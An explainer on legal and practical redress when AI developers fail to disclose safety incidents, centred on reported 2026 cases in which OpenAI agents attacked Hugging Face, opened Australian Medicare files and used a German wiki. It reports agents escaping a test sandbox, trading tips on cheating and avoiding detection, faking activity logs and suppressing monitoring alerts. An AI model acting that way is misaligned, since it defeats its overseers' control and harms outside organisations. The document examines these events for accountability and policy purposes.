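# Redress for undisclosed safety failures at AI developers

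## Hidden safety failures and what can be done about them

An undisclosed safety failure is an incident, test result or lapse in promised safeguards that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer has not reported to those entitled to know. Redress is whatever corrects such a wrong afterwards, from a late notice to a court-ordered payment. The subject drew wide attention in 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents had entered or misused other organisations' computer systems during training and testing. An AI agent works through a task on its own, for instance by browsing the web and running code, whereas a chatbot only answers. OpenAI gave its public account of several of these episodes weeks or months after they happened.

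### Developers, tests and promises

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's statute, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies work at that scale. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, on behalf of four non-profit groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The legal definition depends on training, so it also covers models that are never sold. This matters because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model chiefly responsible for the worst incident of the year was one that the company kept for internal research.

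A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. One such test, ExploitGym, recurs below. It has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. For 198 of these tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July 2026. Results depend heavily on test conditions, so a published score means little without them. To see what its models could do, OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later measured how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

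The system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer writes it, chooses most of the tests and holds the underlying records, but the card can still contain unwelcome news. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessor. This meant that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out while working, revealed less about possible misbehaviour than before. The American senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) raised the disclosure in a letter to the company.

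While a system card describes one model at one moment, a safety framework sets out the developer's rules for what it will do in the future. These published rules cover which risks the developer tests for and how it will respond when a result crosses a threshold, such as by adding a safeguard, restricting access, or holding back a release. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers revise these frameworks, so anyone alleging a breach has to find the version in force when it occurred.

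### Five kinds of undisclosed failure

Sometimes a developer knows of an incident and does not report it. The affected organisation then needs prompt notice above all, because it cannot fix a vulnerability or check its records until it hears of the problem. The main questions in these disputes are usually when the company knew and whose knowledge counts as the company's. For example, an engineer may have seen something in May that the managers handling an emergency in July had never heard about.

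A withheld or late evaluation result is harder to spot, since it leaves no damaged server and often no trace outside the company. If OpenAI had left the finding about Astra's reasoning out of its launch material, customers would have had little way of knowing. The obvious redress is to publish the result with the test conditions, and ideally to have outsiders repeat the test. If the model is already in use, users may also want limits on it until the results are available.

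A misleading public statement at least gives complainants specific words to compare with the facts. Readers can ask for a correction, and consumer or securities law may also provide for penalties or damages. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its experimental testing. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the July attack. That admission helps the state's case but does not prove it, because much depends on the exact wording of the assurances.

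A company that breaks its own safety framework commits a different kind of wrong, since its promise may have been honest when it was made. The natural redress is for the company to do what it promised, such as running the omitted test, installing the missing safeguard or delaying the release. It is harder to establish who may demand this, because a voluntary rule binds a company only through something else, such as a contract or a statute. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A complainant also has to distinguish the published framework from internal policies, which may set stricter rules that outsiders have never seen.

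A developer may not have detected the failure. It then has nothing to report, and a penalty for silence does not address the fault, which lies in the monitoring. More useful remedies are searching old records, notifying everyone the search identifies, and improving detection. Once someone at the company recognises the failure, it becomes known but unreported, so a single episode can call for both kinds of redress.

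### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its case is mainly one of late detection, though OpenAI had earlier warnings. The dates are the ones OpenAI published, except for that of the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- Late May 2026: an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
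- 27 June: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after agent activity had knocked out an internal service. Staff repaired the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.
- 11–13 July: agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly.
- 19 July: an OpenAI security alert set off an investigation.
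- 20 July: OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.
- 21 July: OpenAI made its role public, having notified Hugging Face.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a full technical report.

By this account, OpenAI's alarm came six days after the attack ended and three days after the victim went public. The California Attorney General gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In that version, OpenAI's own monitoring played no part in the discovery.

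OpenAI's explanation is partly organisational. The people leading the response on 5 July did not know what the other team had seen in May, and the company concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. By its own estimate, its current, post-incident monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also announced, among other changes, that for the most severe alerts staff are to pause the activity in question if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

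### The Medicare files

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and the government agency Services Australia runs its statistics portal. The timeline below is based mostly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

- 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia): an OpenAI agent with a research task on medical spending opened non-public files on the portal.
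- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, following a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: agency staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirmed the weakness, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
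- 19 September: the office of Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, informed the prime minister's office.
- Late September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York.
- 6 October: OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Albanese objected to the 84 days between the event and the email. Based on the internal record of 12 August, for up to 55 days OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, but it then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. A fine for late reporting could apply only to the period when OpenAI knew, and the earlier period raises the question of why nobody noticed.

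OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Its email offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Incomplete facts may explain some of the 29 days, but they don't explain why OpenAI used a public tip-off address to report a breach of a government system.

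On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for model behaviour that departs from what people intended. The six incident reports published with it did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware points to a provision that may explain the omission, under which cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, with an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying public disclosure is reasonable because others could exploit an unrepaired weakness once they know about it, but that is no reason to delay telling the organisation that has to repair it.

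### The German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to exchange tips for cheating on their tasks and avoiding detection.

- Late May 2026: the agents' edits began. They eventually numbered more than 15,000.
- June: the site's moderators began deleting the pages, and an agent pointed others to a backup page.
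- Late August: Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity.
- 4 September: the researchers published their findings, and the news agency Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.
- 5 September: OpenAI acknowledged the episode in a public statement.
- 7 September: the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI and would not say when.

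How long OpenAI had known is still in dispute, and its statement gave no date. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays the Reuters account, in which officials learned of the activity weeks before publication. A month later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote that the company had reportedly known for months. The site's records give the longer estimate some support. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, explains that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to known OpenAI addresses, and that the researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Blumenthal understood them to mean that OpenAI knew by June. The inference is reasonable, but a visit to a web page does not show that anybody responsible for disclosure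 heard about the activity.

OpenAI said it had not reported the episode because it considered it similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and because the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It also told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter.

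The report to the European Commission complicates a simple charge of secrecy. A developer can inform a regulator and still leave the public and the site's owner to learn the facts from someone else, so anyone who calls a failure undisclosed needs to specify who was not told.

### The notices to other organisations

Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to another small site, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, of misaligned agent activity. According to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI said it was searching roughly 50 petabytes of records and that some models had used internet access in unintended ways or,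 in retrospect, lacked ideal restrictions. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the review would go back to November 2025.

The figure of 100 is the number of people or organisations that received a notice, not the number of break-ins. OpenAI maintains that Hugging Face remains the most severe case it has found. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. One loss of control can affect several organisations or none outside the company, so one number can't be used to check the other.

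### Who may be wronged, and what they might want

| Who | What the silence costs them | Redress they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that agents intruded on | Time in which to repair systems and check what the agents saw or changed | Prompt notice, technical evidence, help with repairs, compensation for the expense |
| Users of the developer's products | A fair basis for deciding whether to rely on the product | A correction, notice of any exposure of their data, refunds or damages |
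| Employees | A safe way to raise what they know | A working channel for complaints, protection from punishment, reinstatement and back pay |
| Investors | An accurate picture of the company's risks | Corrected statements, damages for losses |
| The public | Knowledge of dangers that it bears | Publication, an outside investigation, court orders, penalties |

The interests of an affected agency and the public can conflict. When officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, the head of information security at Services Australia proposed asking OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The agency wanted to be told early and then to control the timing of the announcement. A remedy designed around the agency would not have served Australians who wanted to know what had happened to a public system.

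The kind of notice an affected party needs also depends on its size. Services Australia had security analysts who could test OpenAI's claims against the agency's own logs. The teacher with a chemistry wiki presumably had none, and a notice is of little use to someone in that position unless it explains what the agents did and how to undo it.

Employees are the most likely to know of a safety failure and the easiest for a company to punish for mentioning it. The risk of punishment became visible around the end of September, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan cautions, however, that nobody has shown a link between that information and the undisclosed incidents.

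A general warning may not be enough for investors. Platkin LLP quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. A shareholder can learn from this that the business is dangerous, but not whether a particular test failed last spring. A claim for damages would normally have to identify a specific false statement or omission about something like that test.

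The public's injury is the hardest to put a price on, because most people have no specific losses to list. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, therefore makes more sense than compensation, and the four non-profits are seeking one. State authorities can also ask for civil penalties. These may deter future concealment, but the money goes to public funds, not to the people harmed.

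### The routes in order

An employee may go through every step below. The owner of a hijacked website has no internal channel to use and no job to lose, so they skip the second and fourth steps.

1. Establish what the developer had to disclose, to whom and by when. The duty may come from a statute, a contract or the developer's own published promise. Without one, a complainant can show that a company kept silent but may struggle to show that it broke the law.
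2. Raise the concern inside the company, which may be able to stop the harm within hours and whose response will matter as evidence later.
3. Report outside it, to an authority, an independent expert or a journalist. The choice has consequences, since the law forbids an employer to punish some of these reports and leaves others unprotected.
4. Contest retaliation, if the employer dismisses or otherwise punishes the person who reported.
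5. Obtain an independent review, meaning an investigation by people from outside the developer. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises.
6. Bring enforcement or a lawsuit. A public authority can demand documents before it sues, as California did with a subpoena that CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes; a private claimant generally has to file a case first.
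7. Have the secret evidence heard. A protective order limits who may see a document and how they may use it, and a judge can also examine material in private. Where national security is at stake, some countries allow a closed hearing, from which the court excludes the public and even one of the parties.

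## What developers must disclose, to whom and by when

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main American duties to disclose safety failures come from the states. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) has the AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice, which several leading developers have signed. In all three jurisdictions, developers submit incident reports to a government office, not to the public.

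### The duties in SB 53

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on any "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the response to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.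 The law prescribes no particular standards and leaves the substance to developers, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), points out. A vague framework can therefore satisfy the duty to publish while giving a complainant little to enforce.

The second public document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information is enough. SB 53 does not separately require a developer to amend the report if a test goes badly three months after release. The required summaries cover only catastrophic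 risk, so a developer could leave out a worrying result about another kind of risk.

Every three months, a large developer must privately send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, but its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, so not assessing them could breach the framework.

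All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. These provisions don't require the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered. That organisation can file its own report, because the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page is open to the public. However, Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

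SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Complete silence does not breach this rule, but a partial account might, for example if a company advertised its product monitoring in a way that implied its internal tests had the same protection.

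### Which incidents count

The 15-day duty depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four limbs:

1. Stolen or altered weights: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
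4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

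Summaries of SB 53 differ on whether property damage counts because the act contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition in the Business and Professions Code governs reports to Cal OES, and its clause on model weights covers only death and bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which applies to the whistleblower rules, also covers damage to or loss of property in its weights clause. It extends to all foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. This wider definition affects which employees the law protects but doesn't change what the company must report. If thieves took a model's weights and caused $20 million of property damage without hurting anyone, the weights clause would not require the company to report it to Cal OES. Property damage above $1 billion can count under both definitions through the clause on catastrophic harm, but a fall in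 a company's share value counts under neither.

Legislators narrowed the definition during the bill's passage. The Assembly committee lists several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, and another exempted risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure.

### New York and the European Union

Older descriptions of the RAISE Act are unreliable because an amending bill, available on the New York State Senate's website, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new version closely follows California's law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident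 identically. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical too.

New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that a critical safety incident has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items as California's law. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The reference to reasonable belief may matter as much as the shorter deadline. In California,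 a company that waits until it has all the facts can argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident, which is much harder to argue in New York.

The EU rules cover a broader range of events. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluation non-profit METR, explain that the AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, which sets out one way of complying. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code sets different deadlines for different types of harm and requires far more detail than the American laws, including a root cause analysis, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

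| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signatories from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same definition | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
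| Recipient | Cal OES, or another appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or another appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
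| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Interim report at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

OpenAI's agents were able to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios. It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this.

The provision on stolen or altered weights does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury and nobody has reported that anyone was hurt. The agents could conceivably have reached some weights, since Hugging Face stores a great many models.

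The part of the definition that covers catastrophic harm fits the agents' conduct better, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded OpenAI's control. But the damage was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that smaller losses still count as harm from a risk that could have been catastrophic. The more natural reading, which Arnold and Llerena adopt, is that a risk of mass harm has not materialised until mass harm occurs.

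SB 53 does not define loss of control, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company would seem to qualify. This provision also requires death or injury, so it does not apply here, for the same reason that the provision on model weights does not.

Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought that the models might have deceived OpenAI. But nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so Arnold and Llerena also considered that the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. In August, METR investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks like a deceptive technique, though it would still matter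 whether OpenAI's monitoring relied on the false entries.

The evaluation exception probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and it applies only to this part of the law. To Arnold and Llerena's knowledge, nobody had designed ExploitGym to produce an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

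The hardest condition to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena stress that the attack caused limited financial harm and injured nobody, which puts it far below the mass casualties or enormous losses in the statute. However, the condition concerns risk rather than harm, and the attack involved two of the dangers the statute names, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control. "Materially increased" also implies a comparison with an earlier estimate. OpenAI's internal risk assessments from before and after the attack would be good evidence of any increase, but they are not public.

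On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the METR investigators published their detailed findings, and a court could disagree with him. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

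The agents' earlier escape from OpenAI's test environment may fit the reporting requirement better than the attack does, because the deception provision concerns the developer's own controls. Axios reports that agents turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into a message board and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. If either event qualifies, the deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered it. The 15 days ended on 4 August if they ran from 20 July, when the company connected the attack to its agents. If what one of its teams saw in late May counts as discovering the escape, the deadline for reporting the escape would have passed before the attack began.

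### The Medicare files under SB 53

The case for a report on the Medicare files is weaker. There are no reports of stolen weights, an injury or a loss approaching $1 billion, so only the deception provision could apply. That provision covers only deception against the developer's own controls and monitoring, so it would not be enough that OpenAI's agent got past the Australian government's controls, as it may have done. OpenAI's records would have to show that the agent also deceived OpenAI, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

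On the known facts, an AI agent can enter a foreign government's system without its developer having to report the incident to California. If a report had been required, it would have been due by 27 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. The company emailed Services Australia two weeks after that date.

A later disclosure might better fit the deception part of the definition. According to the attorney general, cited in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that was a critical safety incident depends on how the agents did it, in what setting, and what it revealed about the risk. So far, the state has instead sued for public nuisance and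 unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### The same events under the EU rules

The Hugging Face attack fits the EU categories much more easily, because running unauthorised code on another company's production systems is plausibly a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five-day reporting period began when OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, it ended on 25 July.

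OpenAI could argue that the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model and so falls outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the attack also involved another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, the exclusion would cover only part of the event. OpenAI had also committed to the Code by July, but the European Commission was not due to begin enforcement until August.

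The case for a serious breach or for serious harm to fundamental rights would be stronger if the Medicare files contained personal health information. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports a broader allegation by the attorney general's office that experimental agents gained access to government databases storing sensitive health information. The article does not name the databases, and no court has tested the allegation. The portal's logs could help establish what the agent opened. It is also uncertain whether the EU duty covers harm that occurred entirely in Australia.

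The public cannot check whether OpenAI met any of these deadlines, since the Commission would not say when it received the company's incident report.

### What stays hidden when everyone complies

Incident reports to Cal OES and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature said it exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. Because so few companies train frontier models, readers could often guess which one was involved, and the authorities may have to remove much of the useful detail to prevent this.

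California's attorney general and Cal OES may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision on sharing does not mention the summaries about internal use, which a separate rule restricts to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models may be the most useful to national security officials.

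SB 53 allows a developer to redact its public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. No one outside the company has to approve the redactions under SB 53. The retained copy is useful mainly to an investigator or claimant who later gains a right to see it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

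The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use its most capable model for months without publishing anything about it. The state would receive at most periodic summaries and reports of sufficiently serious incidents.

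Because so much is confidential, even legislators find it hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Proposals for models used inside companies

Arnold and Llerena want the law to require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. They argue that a government cannot know whether an event involved deception or increased the danger until it has investigated, so the duty to make a first report should not depend on those findings.

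Arnold and Llerena also propose that developers disclose much more about each event. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials would have needed to know how strong the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those on public products. They also would have needed to know how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, how quickly it alerted those affected, and what it would change before restarting the tests. Because officials can't anticipate every question, Arnold and Llerena want them to have powers to investigate and to update the reporting rules.

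For routine oversight, they favour regular reports on internal models. They note that METR and other evaluators support this partly because it removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. They add that the law should set minimum standards for the assessments. If a company has to report only the risks it has assessed, it can reduce its reporting by assessing less.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover behaviour like the Hugging Face attack and address the failure to detect it. But the monitoring duty would not by itself require a company that detected such an attack to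 tell the state or the victim.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) agree that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also ask how officials should sort the incident reports. If every blocked attempt to leave a test environment led to a report, a small office could easily overlook the most important one.

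Publishing a precise account of how an agent escaped could help attackers exploit a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. The risk is smaller if developers tell only a regulator. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a simple notice first and a full report after they have contained the incident. The regulator would need secure systems, since a collection of such reports would be an attractive target.

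Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Reports on an unreleased model could reveal its capabilities, its training methods or the company's plans. Arnold and Llerena accept that developers need clear assurances of confidentiality, and suggest allowing them to combine and anonymise some reports. This protects companies but gives the public less information. Customers may learn from a combined report that a type of failure is becoming more common, but not whether the product they use is affected.

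Disclosure could also intensify the race between developers. A company that learns of a rival's breakthrough from a mandatory report might speed up its own work and spend less time on testing. Confidential reports to the government would reduce this danger, as would publishing safety failures without details of the capabilities behind them. When disclosure is voluntary, Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A duty that applied equally to all frontier developers would reduce that disadvantage.

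## Raising a concern inside the company

An employee who discovers an undisclosed safety failure can tell a manager, file a formal complaint, or do both. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a channel for such complaints but leaves most of its design to them.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's disclosure rules, such as a missed deadline for telling Cal OES about an incident.

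The company must give the person who reported the concern a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the complaints and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a complaint accuses. The board therefore learns of each complaint, though possibly three months after it was made. The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and gives the employee no appeal.

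It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only the few specialists in catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide. Developers often hire contractors to test models, but legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous decision may not break any law.

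The act also lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that the information shows a danger or a breach, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, describes a similar standard as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances.

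Suppose a member of a safety team hears a rumour that managers skipped a bioweapons test required by the company's published framework. She believes it and files an anonymous complaint without checking the test register, which she has access to and which shows that the test took place. She was entitled to use the anonymous channel, but if her manager identifies and demotes her, she may have no claim under SB 53 because she relied on a rumour she could easily have checked. If she had checked the register and found no entry, she would probably have had reasonable cause, even if the results later turned up elsewhere.

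### How a complaint moves through OpenAI

Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI can use the Raising Concerns Policy it adopted on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). They can go to a manager or to the Compliance team, which also runs an anonymous reporting service called the Integrity Line. The next steps depend on whether OpenAI treats the matter as misconduct or as an "AI safety concern".

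Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct complaints within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns investigators, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or the security teams, who gather documents and interview those involved. They discuss their findings with departments such as human resources, then agree on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The person who complained should normally receive an update within 30 days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

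When someone raises a safety concern at OpenAI, compliance and subject-matter experts ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision in question with enough information. If so, the experts can leave the decision with those people. Otherwise, they can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

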